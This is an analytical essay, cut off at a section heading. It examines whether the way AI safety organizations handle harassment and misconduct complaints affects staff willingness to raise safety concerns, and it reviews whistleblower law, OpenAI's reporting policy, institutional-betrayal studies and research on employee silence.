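# How AI Safety Organizations Handle Misconduct Claims, and the Effect on Internal Dissent

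## Misconduct claims, dissent and AI safety organizations

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. The companies, nonprofits and funders that do this work face the same complaints as any other employer, such as bullying by managers, harassment by colleagues and lying by executives. How they handle those complaints may affect safety. An employee who sees a harassment complaint end badly for the person who made it may decide that reporting problems is unwelcome, and may later keep quiet about a dangerous model. Nobody has yet measured that whole sequence inside an AI organization. Researchers have studied parts of it in other workplaces, and the rest is inference.

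### The organizations, and what their staff can see

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Their safety teams test those models for dangerous abilities and advise on release, within businesses that make money by releasing them. Independent evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models by agreement with the companies. Research nonprofits, such as Redwood Research, study how to understand or control AI systems. Other organizations fund the field, rent desks to it, train newcomers and run conferences. The community is small, and a young researcher may depend on one organization for a grant and another for a desk without having an employment contract with either. If someone at the shared office harasses her, it may be unclear who is responsible for dealing with it.

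Staff at AI companies often see a danger before anyone else can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, with little outside scrutiny. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Outside evaluators get less time with the models. METR, for example, had three weeks with GPT-5. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to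 account, and that some of them feared retaliation if they tried.

Evidence from other industries is consistent with this. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 27 of the 30 worked for the organization they reported. These lists omit people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, so the figure shows who exposes wrongdoing but not how often insiders do so.

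The point is weaker for nonprofits and funders because few of their staff work with unreleased frontier models. They may instead see a flawed safety result that a lab relies on, or a funder pressuring a grantee to soften a criticism.

### What counts as what

A misconduct claim is a report that someone in the organization harassed, bullied, deceived or otherwise mistreated others, or broke the organization's rules of conduct. A safety concern is a report that an AI system, a test or a decision about either may cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It counts fraud, harassment and discrimination as misconduct, but not "purely interpersonal issues" that break no policy or law. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

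Dissent is broader than either. Kassing (1998), in *Development and Validation of the Organizational Dissent Scale*, defines it as expressing disagreement or contradictory opinions about an organization's practices, policies and operations, and classifies it by audience. The most relevant kind here is dissent expressed openly to superiors who can act on it. Kassing's earlier model, *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing*, traces dissent to feeling apart from one's organization, as someone whose complaint led to no action might plausibly feel.

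Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. The law protects a narrower range of reports. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law and that most states protect only reports of illegality. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, goes further by also protecting certain employees who report a "catastrophic risk". Under *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law), the term requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that most safety concerns fall well short of.

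Retaliation means penalizing someone because they reported a problem. OpenAI's definition covers acts ranging from dismissal and demotion to "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", and it exempts honest feedback and performance management. The exemption is reasonable, but most disputes about retaliation will concern it, since a bad review can be either honest feedback or retaliation.

Three invented cases show how the categories fall.

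- An engineer tells human resources that her team lead sends her sexual messages. This is a misconduct claim. She disputes no decision and says nothing about any AI system.
- A tester objects that his team got four days for a biological-weapons test that the company's own safety plan allots three weeks, and he wants the launch delayed. This is a safety concern and an act of dissent. It may involve no crime: Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law. If a manager knowingly broke the plan, OpenAI's policy would class that as misconduct too.
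- A policy analyst learns that an executive told the board that outside evaluators had cleared a model, when in fact they had reported a serious fault. This is a misconduct claim, because the executive deceived the board, and a safety concern, because the board may now approve something dangerous.

The analyst's complaint is the hardest to classify because it concerns both conduct and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, lists misleading statements to regulators, the public or evaluators among the things a whistleblowing policy might cover, alongside pressure to suppress safety concerns. But organizations often handle conduct and safety separately. OpenAI investigates credible misconduct claims. When a safety concern is escalated, the Compliance team and subject experts review whether the right people are making the decision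 with enough information, and they can refer the matter to a committee of the board. The company states that this review is not a formal investigation. An organization could split the analyst's complaint so that investigators ask whether the executive lied and safety staff ask whether the model is dangerous, while neither group sees the whole complaint. If it mishandled the conduct part, it would also be mishandling a safety concern, even if no one else drew a lesson from the case.

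### How an organization handles a claim

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. The usual failure at intake is that the claim reaches the wrong person, such as a manager who plays it down or, in a ten-person nonprofit, a founder who is the accused's closest friend. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, published in late 2025, objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company against the complainant. The January 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge of the hotline, which removes the conflict only if Compliance does not answer to the same lawyers. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous safety disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter but, according to the text on FindLaw, does not require them to share a report with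 any officer or director it accuses.

Interim protection covers the weeks before an organization has established what happened. The organization can change who reports to whom, separate two people or grant leave. If it does nothing, the complainant may still report to the person she accused. But colleagues may see moving her to another project as punishment, or suspending him as a finding of guilt. OpenAI's general procedure has no interim step, though its appendix for India lets people request such changes during a sexual harassment inquiry.

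The organization next investigates by reviewing documents, interviewing people, and hearing the accused person's answer. The investigation fails when the investigator depends on someone with a stake in the result, asks about only one incident when the complaint describes a pattern, or takes so long that the witnesses have left. It can also fail the accused if nobody tells them the allegation precisely enough for them to reply. Investigations are especially difficult in small communities because almost anyone who understands the setting also knows the parties.

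A finding of "not substantiated" means that the evidence was too weak to support the claim. Organizations and bystanders easily take it to mean that the person who reported the misconduct made it up, which is a different finding and needs its own evidence. At OpenAI, the investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". A manager who knows the team can judge what sanction is proportionate, but may also need the accused to ship a product next month. Excessive penalties can deter reports, because people who only want a colleague to stop may not report him if they expect him to lose his career.

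An appeal gives either side a way to correct a mistake, but OpenAI's policy doesn't include one. Appeals are of little use if the person who made the original decision hears them.

Last, the organization tells people the outcome. OpenAI promises to update the person who made the report within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and to share as much about the result as privacy and the law allow. In harassment and retaliation cases, it may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Colleagues generally learn much less, and may see only that the accused still works there or that the complainant has left. An organization can therefore handle a claim well and appear to have done nothing, or look decisive by dismissing someone without a real inquiry. Staff draw conclusions from what they can see, so this stage may influence them more than the quality of the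 investigation.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a link between misconduct handling and safety runs as follows:

1. People whose misconduct claims an organization treats badly lose trust in it.
2. Their colleagues notice, and lose trust as well.
3. Staff carry the lesson over to safety, and expect that a safety concern would fare no better than a conduct complaint.
4. Nothing else catches the concerns that they then withhold.

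If all four premises hold, the organization misses dangers it would otherwise have found. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴). Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree, so a strong effect on complainants could lead to only a very small effect on a model launch.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and psychologists have a name, institutional betrayal, for the harm an institution does to people who depend on it. It is less clear how far the distrust spreads, whether to one human resources officer, say, or to the whole leadership. Written policies are a poor guide to this, and an employee who has watched a complaint go wrong has better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave Microsoft 75 percent for its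 speak-up culture, citing a passage in the company's framework that offers reporting channels, protection from retaliation and anonymity.

Confidentiality makes the second premise less likely to hold, and office gossip makes it more likely. California's legislators assumed something similar in SB 53. It requires courts considering a temporary order against an employer to weigh the chilling effect on other employees, meaning the drop in reporting among people who have not been penalized but expect to be. This provision reflects the legislators' judgment, not a measurement, and it concerns retaliation over safety reports rather than harassment complaints.

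Most of the disagreement is about carry-over, meaning whether the handling of misconduct claims affects staff's willingness to raise safety concerns. Unlike a harassment complaint, which accuses a person, a safety concern often criticizes a plan, and criticizing plans is part of a researcher's job. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, which don't involve human resources. Concerns that need escalating, however, go to the Compliance team and its hotline, which also receive reports of bullying. Carry-over therefore looks more likely for concerns that a manager has already dismissed than for remarks in a meeting, and those dismissed concerns most need a trusted channel. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from past technological disasters, lends some conceptual support to the idea of carry-over. It treats safety culture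 as what lets a junior pilot override a senior one when safety demands it. If the same culture governs whether a junior employee can accuse a senior one of harassment, damage to it would affect both safety concerns and harassment complaints.

The fourth premise depends on whether someone else, such as a colleague or an outside tester, might notice the problem or speak up about it. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes a commitment to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. But evaluators can also have reasons to stay silent. SB 53 gives them no protection from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower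 Protection Act*, warn that the pending federal bill of that name could leave out evaluators under contract to test frontier models.

Employees can also report concerns outside their organization. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, reviewed six publicly named cases in AI and technology and found that each person tried internal channels before going further. In Beri and Baker's broader sample, however, half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside, and over 80 percent made their last report to someone outside. Many had hesitated because they feared retaliation or doubted that anyone would act, and 57 to 67 percent did suffer retaliation. Everyone in both samples eventually spoke up. Employees who drop a concern after one discouraging conversation don't appear in such samples, so the fourth premise is hard to test from the public record.

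### Rival explanations

Mishandling harassment complaints seriously wrongs the people involved, but it may not affect whether staff report concerns about the organization's models. A researcher can think human resources is useless and still trust the head of safety because she has seen him delay a launch on a junior colleague's advice. If staff who distrust the complaints process report safety concerns as readily as anyone else, that would be evidence that the two are separate.

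A common cause could produce the same pattern as carry-over. Leaders who dislike criticism, or who will excuse anything in a productive researcher, may both mishandle harassment complaints and ignore safety warnings. The two failures would then occur together even among employees who had never heard of a misconduct case. A better complaints process should lead staff to raise safety concerns again if carry-over is at work, but it will probably change little if the leaders are the cause and remain in charge.

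Strict enforcement of conduct rules can itself suppress dissent, because the rules cover much of what dissenters do. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes bullying and harassment, but also unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the unauthorized creation of "alternative communication channels". A company has good reasons for all of these rules, but it can also apply them selectively or use one as a pretext for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accuses of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute the accusation, and Turner, Scorah and Koch see the dismissals as self-policing aimed at safety staff. Even honest enforcement might discourage dissent if staff cannot tell that it is honest. An organization that responded to carry-over by punishing misconduct faster and with less explanation could hear less about safety from its staff than before.

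## Institutional betrayal and what its studies measured

The first premise is that people lose trust in an organization that handles their misconduct claims badly. Most of the relevant research is by Jennifer Freyd, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and her collaborators. They have repeatedly found that people who say an institution treated them badly also describe more distress. In a workplace sample, those who said this also described less attachment to their employer. There is less evidence about trust itself, and their main workplace study found no relation between bad treatment and trust.

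### From abusive relationships to institutions

Freyd set out betrayal trauma theory in the 1990s. According to the theory, abuse by someone the victim depends on, such as a parent, does more lasting harm than abuse by a stranger. Victims who depend on their abuser may also fail to notice or remember the abuse, because noticing it would endanger a relationship they need. Freyd calls this betrayal blindness. In 2007, Freyd and two colleagues published a reply to one of the theory's critics, McNally. The work on institutions relies mainly on the theory's simpler claim, that abuse does more harm when the victim depends on the abuser.

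Freyd, in *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, dates the phrase "institutional betrayal" to talks she gave in early 2008. *Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013) was the first study to measure it. *Institutional Betrayal* (Smith and Freyd, 2014) gives a fuller account and defines it as harm that an institution causes to someone who trusts or depends on it. The harm may come from an action, such as punishing a person for reporting an assault, or from a failure to act, such as not interviewing the accused promptly. The failure may look like a single lapse or a pattern. Trust is not essential, since a person who distrusts the courts may still need one to get a divorce. A researcher whose visa depends on her employer could be betrayed in the same sense even if she never thought well of the company.

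Ordinary unfairness lacks this combination of dependence and harm. A manager who gives the best project to a friend is unfair, but the colleague who misses out has not usually lost any protection she was counting on. The boundary is loose, however. Slides by Freyd on the National Academies website list unpaid extra hours and a lack of sick leave as examples of institutional betrayal, though many people would call those only bad employment practices. The studies use a narrower idea, measuring only an institution's part in some specific harm, usually sexual assault or harassment.

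Institutional betrayal is a separate wrong from the original misconduct. If a team lead harasses an engineer, the company betrays her only if it let the harassment happen through neglect or responded badly. Retaliation is one form of betrayal, and it requires a report. A company can also betray someone who never reported anything, for instance by making the complaints process so obscure that she gives up.

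### The questionnaire

Smith and Freyd's Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire begins with something that has already happened to the respondent. It then asks whether an institution played a role in any of seven ways. In paraphrase, these are:

- taking no steps to prevent this kind of experience
- making it seem normal or unimportant
- making it more likely to happen
- making it hard to report
- responding inadequately to a report
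- covering it up
- punishing the person

Respondents answer yes or no to each item, and the score is the number of yeses, so a cover-up counts as much as a lax atmosphere. A later version has twelve items. *The Insidiousness of Institutional Betrayal* describes one of the additions, which covers suggestions that the experience might affect the institution's reputation.

Smith and Freyd treat the questionnaire as a checklist of events and do not claim that it measures a single underlying trait. Other researchers have looked for groups of related items and found different ones. Dufour (2026), in *Development, Reliability, and Initial Validation of the Fear of Institutional Betrayal Questionnaire*, reviews one analysis that separated failures of prevention from failures of response, and another that found a third group of items about belonging to the institution. Dufour adds that nearly every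 study has altered the questionnaire, which makes scores hard to compare.

For the first premise, the items about response matter most. An organization can score badly on prevention without having mishandled a single complaint.

### The 2013 student study

Smith and Freyd surveyed 514 undergraduates at one public university and analyzed the answers of the 345 women. Of these, 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience, and 46 percent of those women reported at least one form of institutional betrayal. The women also completed a 40-item checklist of trauma symptoms covering anxiety, depression, dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), sleep problems and two kinds of sexual difficulty.

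Betrayal on its own was only weakly related to symptoms. Its correlations with the six symptom scales ran from 0.03 for depression to 0.16 for symptoms typical of sexual abuse, while the number of unwanted sexual experiences correlated with the same scales at between 0.15 and 0.38. In regressions that held the other factors constant, betrayal did not independently predict any symptom. The study's main finding is that the link between unwanted sexual experiences and symptoms grew stronger as betrayal scores rose. Smith and Freyd report this interaction for four of the six scales, but their table marks only two as statistically significant, anxiety and the sexual-abuse symptoms.

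The 10 to 17 percent given in the abstract is the share of variation in these four scales explained by the whole model, including the assaults themselves, not by betrayal alone.

The study also contains very few mishandled complaints. Nine women reported an inadequate response, and five reported punishment. The most common forms of betrayal concerned the atmosphere. Fifty women said that an institution had made such experiences seem like no big deal, and 39 said that it had made them more likely. The study is evidence that a bad institutional setting can make the aftermath of an assault worse, but it provides little evidence about what happens to people who complain and are then treated poorly.

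### Harassment at work

*Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health* (2023) comes closer to an employee's situation. Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd recruited US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and kept 805 who had worked full-time for at least six months and passed checks on answer quality. They analyzed the 317 who reported some sexual harassment at work in the past year, ranging from sexist remarks to coercion. About 55 percent of those 317 reported at least one form of institutional betrayal on the twelve-item questionnaire.

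The same study was the first to measure institutional courage, Freyd's name for the opposite of betrayal. An institution shows this courage when it looks for the truth about its own failures, is open about them, and makes amends even when doing so hurts its interests. Freyd's example is Oregon State University, which publicly apologized to Brenda Tracy for its response to her rape report more than a decade earlier and then hired her as an adviser on handling sexual assault.

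Smidt and colleagues measured courage with 18 yes-or-no items, such as whether the employer had avoided making it harder for the person to stay in the job. About 76 percent of the harassed employees reported at least one. That is a low threshold, since an employer can satisfy one of the items, "not covering up the experience", by doing nothing. The correlations with each outcome were as follows.

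| Outcome | Betrayal | Courage |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Emotional commitment to the employer | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| Belief that men and women get equal treatment there | −0.35 | 0.25 |
| Intention to leave within a year | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| Avoiding work while on the job | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Trust in management | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Depression | 0.30 | −0.11 (not significant) |
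| Anxiety | 0.23 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Physical symptoms | 0.24 | −0.02 (not significant) |

The figures for commitment and satisfaction are moderate. A correlation of −0.34 means betrayal scores account for about 12 percent of the variation in commitment. With gender taken into account, betrayal and courage together explained 22 percent of the variation in commitment and 24 percent in job satisfaction. Courage also seemed to weaken the effect of betrayal on both, although this interaction added only about 2 percentage points to the variation explained.

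The paper's title claims more about health than its results support. Courage had no significant correlation with any of the three health measures. Among employees who reported very high betrayal, more courage was associated with more physical symptoms. Smidt and colleagues suggest that these employees may have found the supportive gestures insincere, or that a few extreme cases produced the result. However, Freyd lists a 2026 paper on campus sexual assault survivors in which courage weakened the link between betrayal and trauma symptoms.

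### The missing link with trust

The zero correlation for trust in management fits poorly with the first premise, which is about trust. Smidt and colleagues expected a negative correlation and say the result differs from their other findings and from an earlier study of patients' trust in health care.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the trust result. The trust scale asked participants whether words such as "qualified" and "consistent" described their managers, but a complainant needs to believe in more than a manager's competence. Scores on the scale also correlated at just 0.12 with job satisfaction and 0.15 with commitment, although people who trust their managers usually like their jobs better. The scale may not have worked properly in this sample, even though its items correlated strongly with one another.

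Another possible explanation is betrayal blindness, the idea that people who depend on an institution tend to overlook its failures. If so, some badly treated employees will go on trusting it, and those with the most to lose by leaving may trust it longest. The theory behind institutional betrayal therefore doesn't straightforwardly predict the first premise. Nobody has tested this explanation against the trust result, and because the theory's proponents did not expect that result, there is reason to be cautious about counting it as support for the theory.

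The premise is still plausible. Employees who feel less attached to an employer, think it treats women unfairly and plan to leave have probably lost some kind of confidence in it, though this is an inference from related measures.

### Whistleblowers as victims

Someone who reports wrongdoing depends on the institution to investigate the report and protect her from reprisals. In *Institutional Betrayal and Gaslighting* (2018), a paper on nurses who report misconduct, Kathy Ahern argues that gaslighting, along with reprisals, explains why whistleblowers fare so badly. Gaslighting is manipulation that makes a person doubt her own perceptions and sanity. In her account, the institution allows reprisals, explains each one away, and then describes the whistleblower as overreacting to normal events.

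In an interview for Retraction Watch's *How institutions gaslight whistleblowers* (2018), Ahern gave examples of this. Officials repeatedly assure the whistleblower that they take her seriously, but nobody investigates the reprisals, while complaints against her move quickly. Criticism of her work begins only after her report. Supervisors describe unfair treatment as a personality clash. Ahern says the resulting distrust can look like paranoia and the need to be believed can look like obsession, which makes the official claim that she is unstable seem more credible.

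Ahern argues from existing literature and reported cases, with no new data on how often the pattern occurs, and she says her account needs empirical testing. Martin (2025), in *Gaslighting whistleblowers*, published in the newsletter of Whistleblowers Australia, says the pattern happens to some whistleblowers but certainly not all. Ahern's account is most useful for explaining how someone could come out of a complaint distrusting everyone in an organization, including people who had no part in the original problem. A safety researcher who had been through this would have little reason to think a different office would treat her better.

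### A fair investigation that finds against the complainant

Suppose an engineer reports sexual harassment by her team lead. The company brings in an investigator with no ties to either of them, who interviews every witness she names and finds the evidence too weak to support the claim. The company explains the finding to her without suggesting that she lied and moves her to a different manager at her request, but she still feels betrayed.

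Whether the company has betrayed the engineer depends on the definition. The 2014 definition requires only that an institution harm someone who depends on it, and an adverse finding may well harm her. Smidt and colleagues require the harm to be intentional or negligent, which rules this case out. On her own page, Freyd refers to a failure to protect or support people who had "a reasonable expectation of protection". The engineer could reasonably expect a careful inquiry and safety from reprisals, but not a particular verdict. This last definition seems the best of the three. It fits procedural justice, which Dufour describes as a decision process that people see as fair whatever its outcome. It also allows for the possibility that the harassment happened but a careful investigator could not establish it, in which case she has suffered a real harm that the company did not cause.

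The questionnaire cannot make this distinction reliably. Smith and Freyd stress that it asks what the institution did, not how betrayed people felt. That is a sensible precaution, but "responding inadequately" is still a judgment. An engineer who knows that the harassment took place may honestly tick that item after a flawless investigation, and she may tick "covering up" because confidentiality rules kept the report from her. None of these studies compared the answers with case files or included the institution's account.

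Ahern's test is weaker. She told Retraction Watch that the typical symptoms are "definitive" of gaslighting if they follow a report that ended with the conclusions that there was no evidence of misconduct and that the employee was unstable and underperforming. Both conclusions are sometimes true, so anyone applying the test would wrongly accuse some honest investigators of gaslighting.

The accused also depends on the employer. In *Applying an Institutional Betrayal Lens to Caregiver Perceptions of Child Maltreatment Investigations*, Rosenthal, Christl and colleagues extended the concept to 32 caregivers because caregivers rely on the child protection system to keep their children safe. By the same reasoning, a company could betray a team lead by dismissing him without hearing his answer to the allegation.

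The first premise may not depend much on whether the company actually betrayed the engineer, since her trust may fall just as far if she only believes it did. But a company that has already been fair has fewer options than one that treated her badly, which can treat the next person better.

### How far the findings can be trusted

All the figures above come from people who described, in one sitting, how an institution had treated them and how they currently felt. Someone who is depressed or about to quit may remember an employer's response as worse than it was, which would produce the same correlations even if the response had not caused the depression or the decision to quit. Smidt and colleagues acknowledge that data from one point in time cannot show which caused which.

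Two later studies partly answer the objection. Adams-Clark's dissertation found that institutional betrayal on campus was consistently associated with higher posttraumatic stress over six months. *The lingering wounds of betrayal* (2026) followed 600 Israeli adults after the attack of October 7, 2023. Those who reported betrayal by trusted authorities shortly after the attack had more anxiety, depression, posttraumatic stress and burnout a year later, even after the researchers accounted for earlier symptoms. That makes it less likely that distress merely colored people's memories. But the study used a different measure of betrayal, and it examined a national disaster, which is very different from a personnel complaint.

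A more serious assault might lead to both more distress and more dealings with the institution. In *Contextual Factors Associated with Posttraumatic Stress Among Campus Sexual Assault Survivors*, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2026) studied 245 students and found that institutional betrayal predicted posttraumatic stress even after controlling for history of assault, self-blame and avoidance. These controls help, but they cannot account for every difference between people.

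Self-selection is less of a problem in the student studies than one might expect, because students at this university sign up for research without knowing the subject, and only 4 of the 1,921 who read Adams-Clark and Freyd's consent form declined to go on. The workplace sample includes only people with current full-time jobs, so it leaves out those who were driven out of work by a badly handled complaint and may understate the worst effects.

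The broadest overview is a scoping review by Christl, Pham, Rosenthal and DePrince, *When institutions harm those who depend on them* (2024), which maps 37 studies without calculating an average effect. *When Institutions Betray* (Pham, Christl and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports that all 15 studies with a mental health outcome found more distress among people who experienced betrayal on top of an assault or similar trauma than among those who experienced the trauma alone. Most of the 37 studies took place in universities, the military and health care. The reviewers call for research that follows people over time in more varied institutions.

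Many of these researchers also know one another. Freyd founded and leads the Center for Institutional Courage, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, and the three people who wrote the workplace study all have ties to the Center or to her laboratory. The review came from the laboratory of Anne DePrince, whom the Center's *A Scoping Review of Institutional Betrayal* names as its senior advisor. Such ties are common in a young field and do not make the results wrong, but replications by people with no stake in the concept would be valuable.

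### Willingness to report

Neither the 2013 study nor the 2023 study measured whether people would report a problem again. The closest evidence is *Factors of Institutional Betrayal Associated with PTSD Symptoms* (Adams-Clark, Harsey and Freyd, 2024), a survey of 178 students who had been sexually assaulted by another student. The researchers asked about barriers to using campus services, including shame, a belief that the assault was not serious enough, and an expectation of bad treatment. Students who reported more institutional betrayal also reported more of these barriers. When the researchers analyzed several factors together, a bad campus climate predicted the expectation of bad treatment.

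This supports a narrow version of the argument, that people who think an institution tolerates assault are reluctant to report an assault to it. It does not show that the same students would hesitate to report a fire hazard or a faulty experiment. None of these studies measured willingness to raise safety concerns, about AI or anything else, and Pham and colleagues' summary does not list such concerns among the outcomes. Separate research covers how a case affects colleagues who only hear about it.

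Betrayal does not always make people quieter. Pham and colleagues report that several studies linked it to later behavior, including campaigning against sexual assault on campus. An employee who has given up on the complaints process may stop reporting problems to her managers and tell a journalist or a regulator instead, so the public might still learn of them.

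## How staff decide whether to speak, and what they learn from others' cases

The argument's second premise is that colleagues notice how an organization treated someone and lose trust as well. Most employees never file a misconduct claim. They learn about the process by watching or hearing about other people's cases, and they draw on that knowledge when they have something to report themselves. Researchers who study employee voice know a good deal about the reasons people give for keeping quiet, but much less about how one person's case changes another person's decision.

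### Fear and futility

People mostly keep quiet at work because they expect to suffer for speaking or expect nothing to change. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also taking part-time business classes. Thirty-four could recall an important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Most gave several reasons. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging a relationship they relied on, 10 thought speaking would make no difference, and nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. Eight worried about hurting someone else. One woman held back because she liked her boss and thought he would feel she was snitching.

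Milliken and colleagues suggest, in a part of the paper they call speculative, that people who think of a colleague as a troublemaker trust her less and tell her less, so she struggles to get their cooperation, and over time her work and career suffer. This makes retaliation harder to judge, because a manager who later gives her a poor review may be describing her work honestly, even though she lost the promotion as a result of reporting a concern.

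Some people keep quiet without feeling afraid. In four studies summarized in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that speaking up can simply seem "wrong or out of place". They identified five beliefs about authority behind this silence, including that criticism is bad for a career. Employees can hold these beliefs even when their managers have done nothing to encourage them, so staff at an organization that has never punished anyone for speaking up may still act as though it would.

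Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, is best known for her work on psychological safety, which is people's belief that they can take an interpersonal risk, such as admitting a mistake or contradicting someone senior, without being humiliated or punished. It doesn't include the belief that speaking up will achieve anything. A team can feel safe telling its manager about a problem and still be sure that he will ignore it.

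Several surveys have found that employees stay silent more often because speaking up seems futile than because they are afraid. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes Detert and Ethan Burris on the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26 percent of respondents had withheld problems or ideas because speaking seemed futile, and 20 percent because they feared the consequences. In a large multinational company the two also studied, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear. The gap was similar among Irish hospital doctors. *I feel I have no voice* (Creese, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online survey from late 2019, which 1,070 of the 5,356 doctors invited answered. About a quarter of those who answered the relevant question, 227 doctors, said they would not raise concerns about their own working conditions. Of the 200 who explained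 why, 140 gave reasons that Creese and colleagues classed as apathy, mainly that nothing would change, and 78 gave reasons of fear, including 18 who gave both.

The ranking depends on what researchers ask and how they count the answers. Milliken and colleagues split fear into several categories, and if they had combined these, futility might well have come second. The Cornell question also covered ideas for improvement. Accusing a manager of harassment puts a person's career at risk in a way that suggesting a better meeting schedule does not, so fear probably matters more for misconduct claims than these surveys suggest.

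Other research points more firmly to fear. Sherf and colleagues reviewed studies of thousands of employees and concluded that how often people volunteer ideas is almost unrelated to how often they deliberately hold something back. According to a summary on Research Square, they found that silence depends mainly on a lack of psychological safety, while voice depends more on people's sense that their opinions matter. *When is silence golden*, a separate meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), also found that psychological safety explains much of the variation in silence. These findings are hard to reconcile with surveys in which people who stayed silent mostly cite futility. One possible reason is that people find it easier to tell a researcher that nothing would have changed than to admit they were scared.

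If voice and silence are largely separate, a lively discussion forum is poor evidence that staff aren't withholding anything. An engineer may propose improvements every week and never mention that her manager bullies people. Similarly, Detert, Burris and a colleague argue in an article reprinted by BusinessDay that bosses often miss their workers' self-censorship partly because those workers do sometimes speak up.

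Managers' beliefs contribute to the problem. Morrison and Milliken, who in 2000 introduced a model of silence as shared across an organization, explain in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* that managers tend to see criticism from subordinates as less accurate than criticism from above and more threatening to their credibility. Many also assume that employees are out for themselves. A manager who thinks this way will see a complaint as self-serving, and staff who know the manager will expect that.

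Both reasons are stronger for junior employees, who are easier to ignore and easier to punish. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys described by NYU Stern, Morrison and two colleagues identified feeling powerless as a key cause of silence. Almost a third of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees blamed their silence on their own inexperience or low rank. In the United States, employers can also fire about three-quarters of workers for nearly any reason because they are employed "at will", as Detert notes in Batten School's *Quiet quitting and great resignation have common cause*.

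### Weighing the odds

An invented example shows how fear and futility combine. An engineer is deciding whether to report that her manager bullies junior staff. Being heard, which here means that the organization looks into it and the bullying stops, is worth 10 to her. Retaliation would cost her 30. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of being heard and a 10 percent chance of suffering retaliation. The expected value of reporting is:

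0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +2

Saying nothing counts as zero, so she reports. If she instead puts the chance of being heard at 30 percent and the chance of retaliation at 20 percent, the result is:

0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = −3

Now she stays silent. The table adds the two cases in which only one of her estimates changes.

| Chance of being heard | Chance of retaliation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +2 |
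| 30% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | −1 |
| 30% | 20% | −3 |

Retaliation would harm her three times as much as being heard would benefit her, so she speaks only if she thinks being heard is more than three times as likely as retaliation. If the organization leaves the risk of retaliation at 20 percent, it has to convince her that her chance of being heard is above 60 percent, which few organizations could honestly promise.

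The 10 is the value she places on being heard, and it would be higher if more were at stake for other people. If it were 100, she would speak even at the worse odds, since 0.3 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 is +24. Some of the Irish doctors seem to reason this way. One junior doctor told Creese and colleagues that it was wiser to put up with bad working conditions, because the consultants who would hear a complaint also write references and sit on interview panels. The same doctor said they would "immediately" raise a concern about a patient's care, and had done so before. Doctors are also trained and encouraged to speak up about patients, but not about their own working conditions. However, the survey didn't ask about patient safety, so some doctors volunteered these remarks, and nobody checked them against what the doctors had done.

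Real people don't use explicit numbers like these, but Milliken and colleagues think employees do weigh consequences in roughly this way. They also think the arithmetic leaves out emotion. A frightened person more readily remembers things that justify the fear, and so overestimates the danger. The engineer's 20 percent might therefore be a result of her fear as well as a reason for it.

### What one case can teach

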